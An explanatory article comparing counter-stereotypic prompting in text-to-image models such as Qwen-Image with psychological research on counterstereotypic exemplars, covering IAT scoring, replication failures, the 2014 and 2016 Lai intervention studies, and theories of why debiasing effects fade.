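# Counter-stereotypic prompting in image generation, compared with counterstereotypic exemplars in human debiasing

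## What are counterstereotypic exemplars and counter-stereotypic prompts?

Counterstereotypic exemplars and counter-stereotypic prompts are two ways of countering a stereotype with a case that contradicts it. Psychologists use exemplars with people. For example, a student looks at photographs of admired Black Americans, such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Colin Powell, and then takes a timed test of how readily she links Black and White faces with good and bad words. People use counter-stereotypic prompts with image generators. Someone who typed "a mover helping with relocation" and got a picture of a man now types "a woman mover helping with relocation". The mover example comes from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test prompts for image models.

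In both the student's case and the user's, the question is whether any change lasts. The effect on how the student responds may well have faded by next week. A lasting change in the generator would affect what it draws for the next person who asks for a mover without specifying gender.

### Stereotypes, prejudice and exemplars

A stereotype is an association between a social group and some attribute or role, such as men with moving furniture or women with nursing. Prejudice is a liking or disliking of the group as a whole. Someone can hold a flattering stereotype about a group, such as that Black Americans are gifted athletes, and still dislike the group. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) explains that psychologists also reserve the word "prejudiced" for people who endorse negative attitudes or discrimination. A person who sorts White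 faces with good words a little faster therefore does not count as prejudiced for that reason alone.

A counterstereotypic exemplar is an individual member of a group, real or imagined, who contradicts a stereotype of that group. Researchers show people such exemplars to weaken the stereotype. The best-known procedure comes from a 2001 experiment by Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald, which *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The experimenters told participants they were taking a general knowledge quiz. Each trial showed a famous face with two descriptions, both flattering or both damning, and participants picked the true one. The Black people in the quiz were all admired figures, and the White people were all criminals as notorious as Al Capone. Participants then sorted the names by race,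 so that they would notice which group each person belonged to. A control group did the same exercise with flowers and insects.

Counterstereotypic exemplars can also be imagined people. One procedure in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) is a second-person story in which a White man attacks you on the street at night and throws you into the trunk of his car, and a young Black man rescues you.

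The word "counterstereotypic" fits some of these people badly. Kurdi and colleagues point out that many of the admired Black figures are entertainers, athletes or spiritual leaders, and Americans already associate those fields with Black excellence. Michael Jordan, for example, contradicts a negative attitude toward Black people but hardly contradicts a stereotype. Kurdi and colleagues therefore prefer "counterattitudinal", though the older term has stuck and usually covers both. The distinction matters when comparing humans with image models, because a picture can show an attribute (a woman carrying boxes) much more directly than an attitude such as liking. Much of the human evidence concerns attitudes, while the evidence on image models mostly concerns stereotypes.

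### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a timed sorting task that infers the strength of an association from response speed. Faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person taking the test sorts each with a left or a right key. The premise is that two categories that already go together in someone's mind are easier to sort with the same key. The standard test has seven blocks. Here it is for race, with made-up average response times for one person:

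| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces | |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words | |
| 3 | 20 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words | 820 ms |
| 4 | 40 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words | 700 ms |
| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces | |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words | 940 ms |
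| 7 | 40 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words | 850 ms |

In blocks 1, 2 and 5, participants only learn which keys to press. The score compares response times in blocks 3 and 4, where White faces share a key with good words, with those in blocks 6 and 7, where Black faces do. Half the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order because order affects response times.

The scoring rule that Greenwald and colleagues proposed in 2003, now the standard one, gives a number called D:

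1. Subtract block 3 from block 6: 940 − 820 = 120 ms. Divide by the standard deviation of this person's response times across those two blocks, a measure of how much they vary. If that is 400 ms, the result is 0.30.
2. Do the same for blocks 4 and 7: 850 − 700 = 150 ms. With a standard deviation of 300 ms, the result is 0.50.
3. Average the two. D is 0.40.

Errors count as slow responses. One version of the rule replaces the time of each wrong answer with the block's average time for correct answers plus 600 ms. Scoring divides the difference by the person's own standard deviation because people who respond slowly to everything also tend to show larger gaps in milliseconds, which would make them look more biased than they are.

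A positive D on the race test means that the person sorted faster when White was paired with good and Black with bad. The scale runs from −2 to 2. The usual cut-offs are 0.15 for a slight bias, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one, so the person in the table has a moderate bias. *Implicit and explicit racial prejudice and stereotyping toward Black (vs. White) Americans*, a study of genetic counselors, uses these cut-offs. Other versions of the test measure stereotypes. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, for example, the groups are men and women, career and family replace good and bad, and a higher D means a more stereotypical association.

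A D score on the Implicit Association Test is relative, so someone who likes both groups but likes White people more can get the same D as someone who dislikes both. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend reading "implicit" as "indirectly measured", with no claim that the association is unconscious. The correlation between two sittings of the test averages about 0.50, which is high enough for comparing groups but too low to judge one person from one sitting. Critics have disputed whether a D of zero marks the absence of a preference. That dispute matters a good deal for claims about how many people are biased, and much less for experiments, which compare group averages.

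People tend to score closer to zero the second time they take an IAT, even with no intervention in between, so experimenters have to account for practice. A lower second score is weak evidence that an intervention worked without a control group that also took the test twice.

A changed score need not mean a changed association, which matters for whether a change lasts. Lai and colleagues note this, and they included a sham treatment that taught participants to fake the test by slowing down when Black and bad shared a key and speeding up when White and bad did. Suppose the person in the table slows down by 120 ms in block 3 and by 150 ms in block 4. Both differences disappear and D drops to zero, but every association stays the same. This is surface compliance, meaning output that satisfies the instruction or the measure while the underlying tendency is unchanged.

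Honest participants can produce a milder version of the same thing. They already knew who Martin Luther King Jr. was. As Kurdi and colleagues observe, an exemplar might change what a person has stored about a group, or it might just briefly bring to mind some of what was already there. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a test taken straight afterward.

### Cohen's d

Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. Suppose one group sees the exemplars and another sees flowers and insects, and both then take the race IAT. The flower group has an average D score of 0.50, and the exemplar group has an average of 0.30. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.40, d is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.5. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The groups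 still overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of the flower group score below the exemplar group's average.

An IAT's D is easy to confuse with Cohen's d, but D divides by the variation in one person's response times, whereas Cohen's d divides by the variation between people.

A single d also doesn't measure how long an effect lasts. If the same two groups return a week later and average 0.45 and 0.41, d has fallen to 0.1. Retention is the share of an intervention's immediate effect that remains after the intervention ends, which in this case is one fifth.

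### How a text-to-image model works

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. In training, a computer takes a picture with a caption, adds random noise to it, and has a neural network estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error,

‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, ε̂ the network's estimate, xₜ the noisy picture, t the amount of noise and c the caption in numerical form. Over a very large number of captioned pictures the network picks up what tends to go with which words. If most pictures captioned "mover" show men, then good estimates for that caption lean toward men.

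Qwen-Image, an open model that appears repeatedly in research on stereotypes, has a fairly typical design. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts. A text encoder, which is a language model with about 7 billion parameters, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network with about 20 billion parameters then generates a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder expands into pixels. The newer *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same three parts, with a later language model as the encoder.

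Image generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the encoded prompt to estimate the noise, and the program removes some of it. Dai and colleagues ran Qwen-Image for 50 steps per picture. Shapes emerge gradually, and any person who appears must have some gender, age and skin color, even if the prompt didn't mention them.

The starting noise comes from a random seed, an integer that the user or the program picks. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) makes explicit that the seed only selects the noise, and that with a deterministic sampling method and fixed settings, the prompt and the noise together determine the picture. The same prompt therefore gives a different picture when the seed changes, while changing one word and keeping the seed shows the effect of that word from that starting point. A stereotyped default is a model's tendency to fill in the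 stereotypical attribute when the prompt leaves it open. A single image can't establish this tendency, because it depends on how often the attribute appears across many seeds.

A prompt is an input to the network and doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. Those stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. The student who saw the photographs, by contrast, might still be affected by them afterward. The prompt for the woman mover influences the next picture only if the surrounding software passes the old words along with the new request.

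Many systems use prompt rewriting, which means changing a user's prompt, usually with a language model, before generating the image. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers mention a "prompt enhancer" for requests that the model could fulfill if they were phrased better. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to make the images less stereotypical. For "A mover helping with relocation", it returned a prompt describing a professional mover "dressed in work attire". When they also gave it the specific stereotype, it returned "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender."

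A system can also add text without visibly rewriting the prompt. Qwen-Image wraps each prompt in a standing instruction to describe colors, shapes, textures and so on, and the encoder processes the two together. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studies such system prompts, which direct the language model to interpret and expand what the user typed. So the text encoded for the denoiser often differs from what the user typed.

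### Kinds of prompt

A neutral prompt, such as "a mover helping with relocation", leaves the stereotype-relevant attribute unstated. It is neutral only for that attribute. Another example from Dai and colleagues, "A woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom", specifies gender but not race, so it can serve as a neutral prompt for race.

An anti-stereotype prompt names an attribute that contradicts the stereotype, such as "a woman mover helping with relocation". The label is based on a recorded association, not on whether the picture is fair or flattering. Dai and colleagues pair the neutral prompt "A person sprinting on a track field" with a stereotype prompt for a Black sprinter and an anti-stereotype prompt for a White one.

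An avoidance instruction is a general instruction that doesn't specify what to draw instead, as in "a mover helping with relocation, avoid stereotypes". The rewritten prompt with "regardless of gender" is also an avoidance instruction because, although it mentions gender, either a man or a woman would satisfy it.

A "directional prompt" is any prompt written to push the output against a stereotype already observed in it. The term covers both anti-stereotype requests and avoidance instructions, which need different checks. If the request is for a female mover, anyone can check a single picture to see whether the mover is a woman. A single picture of a male mover is still consistent with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, since many movers are men. To find out whether that instruction had any effect, a tester has to generate many pictures with it and many without it, then decide which possibly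 stereotyped features (the mover's gender, build, race, clothes) to compare.

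## How long do counterstereotypic exemplars change people's responses?

One session with counterstereotypic exemplars can immediately change people's scores on an implicit test, but the change is usually gone within a few days. Psychologists took about fifteen years to establish this, partly because few of them brought participants back for a second test.

### The early experiments

In the 1990s, many psychologists thought that implicit associations could hardly be changed. John Bargh called them a "cognitive monster" because he believed people could do very little to control a stereotype once it came to mind automatically. A few experiments published in 2000 and 2001 made psychologists more optimistic that these associations could change.

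In 2000, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues reported three studies in which participants trained to reject stereotypes over hundreds of trials. They answered "no" when a picture of a skinhead, for example, appeared with a stereotypical trait and "yes" when the trait went against the stereotype. Two of the studies measured the result with a primed Stroop task, in which participants briefly see the name of a group and then name the color of a trait word. If the group name has already brought that trait to mind, the word's meaning interferes and participants answer more slowly. This slowing shrank after the training, and in the skinhead study it was still smaller 24 hours later. Training on a different group's stereotype did not reduce it.

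In their 2001 experiments, Irene Blair, Jennifer Ma and Alison Lenton asked participants to spend a few minutes imagining a strong woman, including what she was like and what she could do. Afterward, these participants linked strength with men less readily than people who had imagined something neutral, such as a vacation. The effect appeared on several implicit measures, so it probably wasn't produced by a quirk of one test. But participants took the tests right after the exercise, so the experiments didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

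Dasgupta and Greenwald (2001) tested whether the effect of exemplars lasted until the next day. Their quiz about admired Black and notorious White Americans became the model for most later work on exemplars. The main comparison was between 18 students who saw these exemplars and 15 who saw flowers and insects. According to Kurdi and colleagues, the difference between the two groups on the race IAT was a Cohen's d of 0.94, which is very large for a quiz that took a few minutes. When the students took the test again after 24 hours, the exemplar group still showed a weaker preference for White people. Their self-reported racial attitudes didn't change at either point. Another 15 students saw disliked Black people and admired White people, and their IAT scores didn't change.

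With only 33 people in the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around that d runs from about 0.2 to 1.7, so the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

### Retests of the exemplar effect

In 2010, Jennifer Joy-Gaba and Brian Nosek repeated the exemplar procedure with much larger samples. They found effects of d = 0.17 and d = 0.14, each less than a fifth of the original. The results were similar for students and other volunteers, and for people who took part in a laboratory and online.

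Kurdi and colleagues, including Dasgupta herself, then ran seven online experiments with 6,953 volunteers. The first two followed the 2001 procedure closely, but the team replaced Bill Cosby and Tiger Woods, who no longer worked as admired figures, with Morgan Freeman and Stevie Wonder. The effect had disappeared, with d at 0.02 among 1,108 Americans in the first experiment and −0.04 among 360 in the second. It was also absent when the team chose exemplars whom people liked or disliked more intensely, and when they replaced the celebrities with unfamiliar people.

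The effect returned when participants noticed the pattern. In the sixth experiment, the instructions referred to admired Black people and disliked White people, every description mentioned the person's race, and d was 0.18. In the seventh, participants no longer chose the right description but simply watched each face appear with a label such as "civil rights leader". The average D score was 0.37 for people who saw flowers and insects, 0.26 for people told only to learn how two types of faces went with two types of descriptions, and 0.19 for people told the pattern in advance. Across all seven experiments, people who could report the pattern afterward showed about twice the shift of those who couldn't.

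In the fifth experiment, one group saw no exemplars and only read, several times, that Black faces would later appear with pleasant images and White faces with unpleasant ones. Reading this lowered the average D more than watching the pairings did. The average was 0.12 for this group, 0.23 for people who watched 36 such pairings, and 0.38 for the control group.

The shift looks suspiciously like people giving the experimenters what they wanted. Kurdi and colleagues reply that people who want to please should also change their questionnaire answers, which are much easier to control than responses on a timed test, and they mostly didn't. That is a fair argument against deliberate compliance. However, the researchers gave every test immediately, so nobody knows whether the shift would have lasted. They cite a hint from Kurdi and Banaji, who found in 2019 that statements produced the bigger shift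 at first but that the effects of repeated pairings were more stable over time.

Kurdi and colleagues think the original effect was probably real and has shrunk since the 1990s. They suggest that flattering portrayals of Black Americans were less common then, so a quiz full of admired Black people would have surprised participants more and made them more likely to notice the pattern. They doubt that the 2001 result was a false positive, because some of Joy-Gaba and Nosek's experiments also produced significant effects. The critical blog Replication Index, in *Why You Should Not Trust IAT Researchers* (2024), correctly replies that those effects were much closer to zero than to the original. Whatever changed in American society, 0.94 was most likely a big overestimate from a small sample. The 24-hour result comes from the same students, so it is weak evidence that exemplars have lasting effects.

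### The contest of 2014

A trivia quiz is a mild way to present exemplars, and stronger versions do better. In 2014 Lai and colleagues published the results of a contest in which research teams submitted 17 interventions to reduce implicit racial preference. Entries had to follow rules on matters such as length, and the winner was the one that brought its participants' average IAT score closest to zero. The contest ran over four studies with 17,021 participants in total, and teams could revise their entries between studies.

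Eight of the 17 interventions worked. The most effective was the second-person story of the White kidnapper and the Black rescuer, with a d of 0.49. The second person seems to matter, since three of the contest's researchers had earlier found that a third-person version didn't have the same effect. Interventions that asked participants to take someone else's perspective or to think about equality generally failed.

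Even the immediate effects were narrow. In the third study, about half the participants took a version of the test that covered White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The improvement in attitudes toward Black people transferred only weakly to Asian and Hispanic people, whom the interventions didn't target. No intervention consistently changed the racial preferences people reported.

About three in ten of the people who started a study in the contest didn't finish it, and the dropout rate differed between interventions. If people who disliked the story about a Black rescuer were more likely to quit, those who remained would look less biased even if the story hadn't changed anyone. To check for this, Lai and colleagues added a test before the intervention in the fourth study. In their later experiments, dropout didn't differ by intervention and the immediate effects were almost the same size,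 so dropout probably doesn't explain much of the effect.

### What remained after a few days

Everybody in the contest took the test within minutes of the intervention, which was normal for the field. Lai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that Patrick Forscher was then preparing, in which only 22 of 585 studies checked for change beyond a single session. Nine of the 22 found significant lasting change, seven found none and six had mixed results.

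So in 2016 Lai and a larger group of colleagues tested the winners again, this time with a delay. They took the eight interventions that had worked, plus the sham that teaches people to fake the IAT, and compared each with a control group that had no intervention. There were two studies:

- The first had 1,021 students from two North American universities, of whom 872 came back for a second session, on average 3.28 days later. It was too small to settle much. If an intervention had an effect of typical size, the study had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.
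- The second had 5,295 students from 17 American universities, of whom 4,888 came back, on average 1.90 days later. It had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of typical size at either session.

Lai and colleagues report 6,321 participants in total, five more than the sum of these two samples. They set a stricter significance threshold than usual (p < .01) because they ran many tests.

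The table gives the results of both studies combined. A positive d means a weaker preference for White people than in the control group.

| Intervention | What participants did | d at once | d later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid counterstereotypic scenario | Read the story of the kidnapping and rescue | 0.52 | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.18) |
| Implementation intentions | Resolved to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) |
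| IAT practice with exemplars | Practiced sorting Black with good and White with bad, with faces such as Oprah Winfrey and Adolf Hitler | 0.40 | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |
| Competition | Played simulated dodgeball with helpful Black teammates against unfair White opponents | 0.39 | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.21) |
| Threat | Imagined surviving a nuclear war with Black friends and White enemies | 0.32 | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.09) |
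| Multiculturalism | Summarized a text in favor of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |
| Conditioning with a go/no-go task | Pressed a key when a Black face appeared with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.21) |
| Conditioning | Saw Black faces with good words and White faces with bad ones | 0.15 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.13) |
| Faking the IAT (sham) | Learned when to slow down and when to speed up | 1.03 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

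Four of these interventions use counterstereotypic exemplars: the rescue story, the IAT practice, the dodgeball game and the nuclear war scenario. All four reduced the preference immediately, but none had a detectable effect at the second session.

In a study without a control group, the effect of practice could easily look like a lasting improvement. In the second study, people who read the rescue story had an average D of 0.58 beforehand, 0.27 right after it and 0.43 at the second session. The control group, which read nothing, went from 0.58 to 0.48 and stayed there, which is the usual effect of practice. The story therefore accounts for at most 0.05 of the 0.15 drop between the first and last scores.

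Implementation intentions, which are if-then plans, came closest to a lasting effect. In the second study, the later difference was significant at the conventional threshold (p = .026) but not at the stricter one, and Lai and colleagues treat it as a probable false positive. That seems reasonable, because if none of the nine interventions worked, nine independent tests at the conventional threshold would still have about a 37 percent chance of producing at least one significant result.

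A small lasting effect is still possible, even though none was detected. The eight real interventions averaged 0.35 immediately and about 0.06 later, and seven of the eight later figures are above zero. All eight comparisons use the same control group, which weakens this evidence. If that group happened to score a little high that day, every intervention would look slightly effective. The intervals rule out a lasting effect close to the original size.

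### Instructions that applied only to the first test

Several of the interventions also included instructions about what to think. After the rescue story, the researchers told participants that the next task was supposed to confirm that White is bad and Black is good, and asked them to keep the story in mind during it. The dodgeball players had to remember during the IAT how their teammates had helped them. The nuclear war group had to keep thinking about their friends and enemies, and the multiculturalism group had to think "Black = Good".

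In these conditions, people took the first test while still following an instruction to think about the story. By the second session, days had passed and nobody had reminded them. The comparison therefore can't separate the fading of any effect the story had on people's associations from the end of the instruction. Lai and colleagues suggest that a reminder shortly before the second test might restore the effect, but they knew of no systematic test of this.

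However, the lapse of an instruction can't fully explain why the effects faded. The plain conditioning exercise asked participants to memorize words for a recall test and gave them nothing to think about during the IAT. Its small initial effect (0.15) also disappeared. The IAT practice relied more on drill than on a story to hold in mind, and its effect fell from 0.40 to 0.04.

The sham intervention, which taught students to fake the test, produced by far the largest immediate change, twice as large as that of the best real intervention. In the second study, the fakers' average D fell to −0.16, nominally a slight preference for Black people. By the second session it was back to 0.46, almost the same as the control group's. In the contest two years earlier, the same sham had produced a d of only 0.39. Lai and colleagues suspect that students earning course credit follow faking instructions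 more obediently than the online volunteers did. If so, an immediate test partly measures how cooperative participants are.

### How quickly the effects faded

Participants came back at different times, but those who returned sooner didn't show more of the effect in either study. Lai and colleagues conclude that the effects probably faded within about a day.

The timing of the decline can't be estimated much more precisely than that from these data. In the first study, students at one university were accidentally sent the links to both sessions together, and 91 people took the second test less than an hour after finishing the first session. They were spread over ten conditions, with about nine people in each, which is too few to be very useful. Participants also chose when to return. Measuring the decline properly would require randomly assigning people to return after an hour, six hours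 or a day, which these studies didn't do.

The early 24-hour findings therefore don't strictly contradict the 2016 results, because an effect could last one night and disappear by the next. But the 2016 study had around 480 people per condition at the second session, while Dasgupta and Greenwald's had fewer than 20, so a lasting effect of any size should have been easier to detect in the larger study.

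### Attitudes and behavior

Lai and colleagues found little sign that the interventions changed how people behave. If they had, the fading of the effect on implicit scores might not matter much. None of the nine interventions reliably changed people's stated racial preferences at either session. In the first study, participants also answered two questions about affirmative action, and their answers didn't depend on which intervention they had received. The same was true in the second study when participants were asked how motivated they were to avoid prejudice. These are all questionnaire answers, though, and the researchers acknowledged that the two affirmative action questions were a crude measure.

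Forscher and colleagues looked at behavior more directly in a meta-analysis published in 2019, which covers 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Most kinds of intervention changed implicit measures by less than d = 0.30. Their effects on behavior were generally trivial, and the changes in implicit measures didn't explain the changes in behavior that did occur. So even a lasting drop in someone's score doesn't show that they treat others differently.

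### Studies that did find lasting change

Nine of the 22 delayed studies in Forscher's early count found a lasting effect. In one of them, a 2006 study by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio, participants watched for particular targets in a stream of images that included Black faces paired with positive words or pictures and White faces paired with negative ones. Two days later, these participants still showed less prejudice than a control group on a priming test, which measures how much a glimpse of a Black or White face speeds up recognition of pleasant and unpleasant words.

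The two conditioning interventions in the 2016 study work on the same principle, but they had no detectable effect after about two days in a far larger sample. The procedures and tests differed, so one result doesn't rule out the other. The larger study is still the better guide to what a new attempt would find, both because of its size and because its analysis plan was on record before the data came in.

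The best-known longer program is an hour-long "prejudice habit-breaking" session that Patricia Devine and colleagues published in 2012. It taught people about implicit bias and gave them strategies against it, including thinking of counterstereotypic examples. Twelve weeks later, participants had lower IAT scores than a control group, one of the most encouraging results in the field.

A larger study by Forscher, Devine and colleagues in 2017, with 292 people, more than three times the original sample, did not reproduce the training's effect on IAT scores, which fell in the control group as well. But the trained group was still more concerned about discrimination two weeks later. Among participants the researchers contacted again after two years, those who had been trained were more likely to object, on a public online forum, to an essay in favor of racial stereotyping. People may have kept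 what they learned about prejudice, and the will to act on it, while their reaction times returned to normal.

Everyday exposure may also produce lasting change. In a study published in 2004, Dasgupta and Shaki Asgari followed women at a women's college and a coeducational one. The two groups had similar implicit stereotypes about women and leadership on arrival. A year later, the stereotype had disappeared at the women's college and grown stronger at the coeducational one, and the number of female professors the students had met accounted for much of the difference. Other researchers have reported changes in implicit attitudes among white students with a roommate of another race and among students who took a semester-long class on prejudice.

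These exemplars are real people whom someone sees week after week, so they plausibly have more influence than a slide show. But students choose their colleges, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Lai and colleagues also point out that most of these studies tested people while the exposure was still going on. The women's college students still had female professors when they took the second test, so we can't tell from their scores what would happen after they left.

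Children may be an exception to the general pattern. Lai and colleagues cite a Portuguese program in which sixth-graders learned about the music and culture of Cape Verde for six months. They showed less bias against dark skin than classmates who didn't take part for up to two years after the program ended, far longer than any effect in the adult experiments. But being young doesn't guarantee a change. In an experiment with 369 children, Gonzalez, Steele and Baron (2016) had some of them listen to short stories about admirable Black people. The stories reduced implicit bias among children of about 10 but had no effect on those of about 7.

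### Image generators as a source of exemplars

An image generator can also supply counterstereotypic exemplars. A user who asks for pictures of a physicist and gets mostly women has seen several, whether or not they were looking for them. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) tested how such pictures affect the people who see them, in three studies with 1,881 participants.

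Participants used a simulated generator whose output the researchers controlled. Prompts for occupations returned mostly the stereotypical gender, an even balance, or mostly the other gender. A comparison group saw only objects with no gender, such as DVDs. Participants then took an IAT that measures how much more readily people link brilliance with men than with women.

In both studies that made the comparison, people who had seen counter-stereotypic pictures showed less of this bias than people who had seen objects. Stereotypical pictures didn't increase it, possibly because the comparison group already showed a fairly strong bias, and a few more pictures of male physicists add little to what people have been seeing for years.

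The finding resembles the immediate results of the older experiments, and like them it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Sim and colleagues' abstract describes a test after one interaction and mentions no follow-up. Given the 2016 results, it is safest to assume that such an effect fades within days unless a study shows otherwise. Regular users of an image generator would see such pictures repeatedly, which might work better than a single session, but that would need a separate test.

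Users may not welcome counter-stereotypic pictures. In Sim and colleagues' third study, fewer than 5 percent of participants preferred them. Most wanted pictures that matched the real proportions of men and women in an occupation or came closer to an even balance. If the effect does need constant renewal, a company would have to keep showing people pictures that very few of them would choose.

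## Why do the effects in people fade and stay tied to a context?

Psychologists don't agree on why the effects of counterstereotypic exemplars fade. People may store the new information together with the setting where they learned it, so that it has little influence elsewhere. They may treat the exemplar as an exception to the group. Implicit bias may come largely from people's surroundings, which a short experiment doesn't change. The test score may also have changed more than the association it measures. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they differ on what would make a change last.

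### Information stored with its context

In 2009, Robert Rydell and Bertram Gawronski ran an experiment in which the only context was the background color on a computer screen. Gawronski, Rydell and colleagues describe it in *Contextualized Attitude Change* (2018), their review of the research that followed. The experiment had three steps:

1. Participants read statements about an unfamiliar man on, say, a yellow background. Some participants read good things about him and others read bad things.
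2. They then read statements of the opposite kind about the same man on a blue background.
3. The man's picture appeared briefly on yellow, on blue or on a color that hadn't come up before. A Chinese character followed, and participants judged whether it was more or less pleasant than average. People tend to rate the character higher after a glimpse of something they like, even if they try to ignore the picture.

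The results for people who read the good things first looked like this:

| Background behind the picture | What participants had read on that background | Response to the man |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Good things | Favorable |
| Blue | Bad things | Unfavorable |
| New color | Nothing | Favorable |

The second set of statements changed people's responses only when the background was the same color as when they had read it. When the background was a new color, the first impression came back. Psychologists call this renewal, a term from research on animal learning.

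*Generalization versus contextualization in automatic evaluation* (2010), by Gawronski, Rydell and two colleagues, proposes that people pay little attention to the setting while they form a first impression. When something contradicts that impression, the surprise makes them notice the setting, and they store the new information together with that setting. The old impression stays in memory and still guides their reactions in other settings.

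A later experiment tested the claim about attention. Participants read 30 statements about a person, shown on backgrounds that changed color. The 21st statement either fit the first 20 or contradicted them. In a surprise memory test, participants who had read a contradictory statement remembered its background color much better than those who had read a fitting one, who could only guess.

The theory also implies that information learned on many backgrounds should not become tied to any one of them. In one of the 2010 experiments, the contradictory statements appeared on several background colors, and renewal disappeared. Participants gave roughly neutral responses on every background, as if they had averaged everything they knew about the man.

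Background colors are very simple contexts, so the group also tried photographs of real places. The newer information influenced people's responses in places that either looked like the one where they had learned it or were the same kind of place. In other places, the first impression returned.

These effects are real but small. Gawronski, Hu and colleagues pooled 30 of their own experiments, 20 of them unpublished, in *Generalization Versus Contextualization in Automatic Evaluation Revisited* (2015). Some had failed to reproduce the original pattern. The average effect was d = 0.25 for the return of the first impression in its original setting and d = 0.17 for its return in a new one. The theory predicts that the first impression will have less of an advantage in new settings if people also notice the setting while forming that impression, but the pooled data showed no such reduction.

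The context explanation doesn't fit the fading of the exemplar effects very well. In the 2016 durability study, Lai and colleagues ran both sessions online with the same kind of test, so participants were in a similar setting the second time. The theory predicts that the newer information would still influence them there. In animal research, old responses sometimes recover after a delay even in the same place. Something similar may have happened in people, but then the fading would be explained by the delay rather than the setting.

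Another problem comes from preliminary experiments by Gawronski and colleagues, in which participants simply saw neutral pictures paired with pleasant or unpleasant ones. Later pairings reversed the effect of earlier ones in every context. The conditioning exercises in the 2016 study also used such pairings, but their effects still faded.

The theory better explains why an old response survives at all. In *Easier Done Than Undone* (2006), Gregg, Seibt and Banaji found that participants quickly developed an automatic preference for one invented social group over another, but that this preference was then hard to reverse. If a preference only minutes old is hard to reverse, an association built up since childhood should also be hard to change with a short quiz.

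The research on context also casts doubt on studies that did find lasting change. Most of them brought participants back to the same laboratory, so a change could have lasted for weeks there without affecting how participants responded elsewhere. Gawronski and colleagues recommend that follow-up tests take place in a different setting as well as at a later date.

### Exemplars as exceptions

Someone who meets a shy, untidy lawyer may conclude that lawyers are less outgoing and tidy than she thought, or she may decide that this one is unusual and keep her view of lawyers. Psychologists call the second response subtyping.

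Weber and Crocker (1983) compared subtyping with two other possibilities. In "bookkeeping", each contradictory fact shifts the stereotype a little. In "conversion", a few dramatic cases overturn it. They gave all participants the same amount of contradictory evidence, but concentrated it in a few members of the stereotyped group for some participants and spread it over many for others. Under bookkeeping, the stereotype should change equally in both conditions. Concentrating the evidence should change it more under conversion and less under subtyping.

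The stereotype changed less when the evidence was concentrated, as subtyping predicts. When the evidence was spread out, the results were closer to what bookkeeping predicts. In a third experiment, participants seemed to discount the people who most contradicted the stereotype because they considered them unrepresentative. Lucy Johnston and Miles Hewstone reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive models of stereotype change* (1992). Of the factors they measured, only the perceived typicality of the contradictory members explained how much the stereotype changed.

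People also look for reasons to see someone who contradicts a stereotype as atypical. Kunda and Oleson (1995), in *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, had participants read about such a person, for example an introverted lawyer. Some also learned a neutral fact, such as the size of the firm where he worked. Participants who knew nothing else about him tended to revise their view of the group. Those given the extra fact used it to dismiss him as atypical, although it had no obvious connection with introversion.

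Subtyping needn't involve a wish to protect the stereotype. Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, show that ordinary categorization can produce it. Their model sorts people into clusters by similarity and then estimates how likely a new member is to have a trait. Within each cluster, the estimate is

(number of members with the trait + α) / (number of members + 2α)

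where α is the weight of prior expectations when there are two possible traits. Suppose α is 1, and someone has met 20 lawyers who fit the stereotype and 10 who don't. If all 30 belong to one cluster, the chance that the next lawyer fits is 21/32, or 65.6 percent. If the 10 exceptions have their own cluster, the chance is 21/22 in the large cluster and 1/12 in the small one. Weighting those by cluster size gives 66.4 percent. Separating the exceptions protects the stereotype slightly because prior expectations count for more in a small cluster.

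Spicer and Sanborn then showed 116 students up to 90 descriptions of lawyers, in which two-thirds of the personality traits contradicted the stereotype. Students who saw these traits spread across all the lawyers came to expect them more often in lawyers generally. But the evidence for the clustering model is weak. The model fit only slightly better than one with no subtyping, and its best-fitting version put every lawyer in a separate cluster, so it predicted no difference between the two groups of students.

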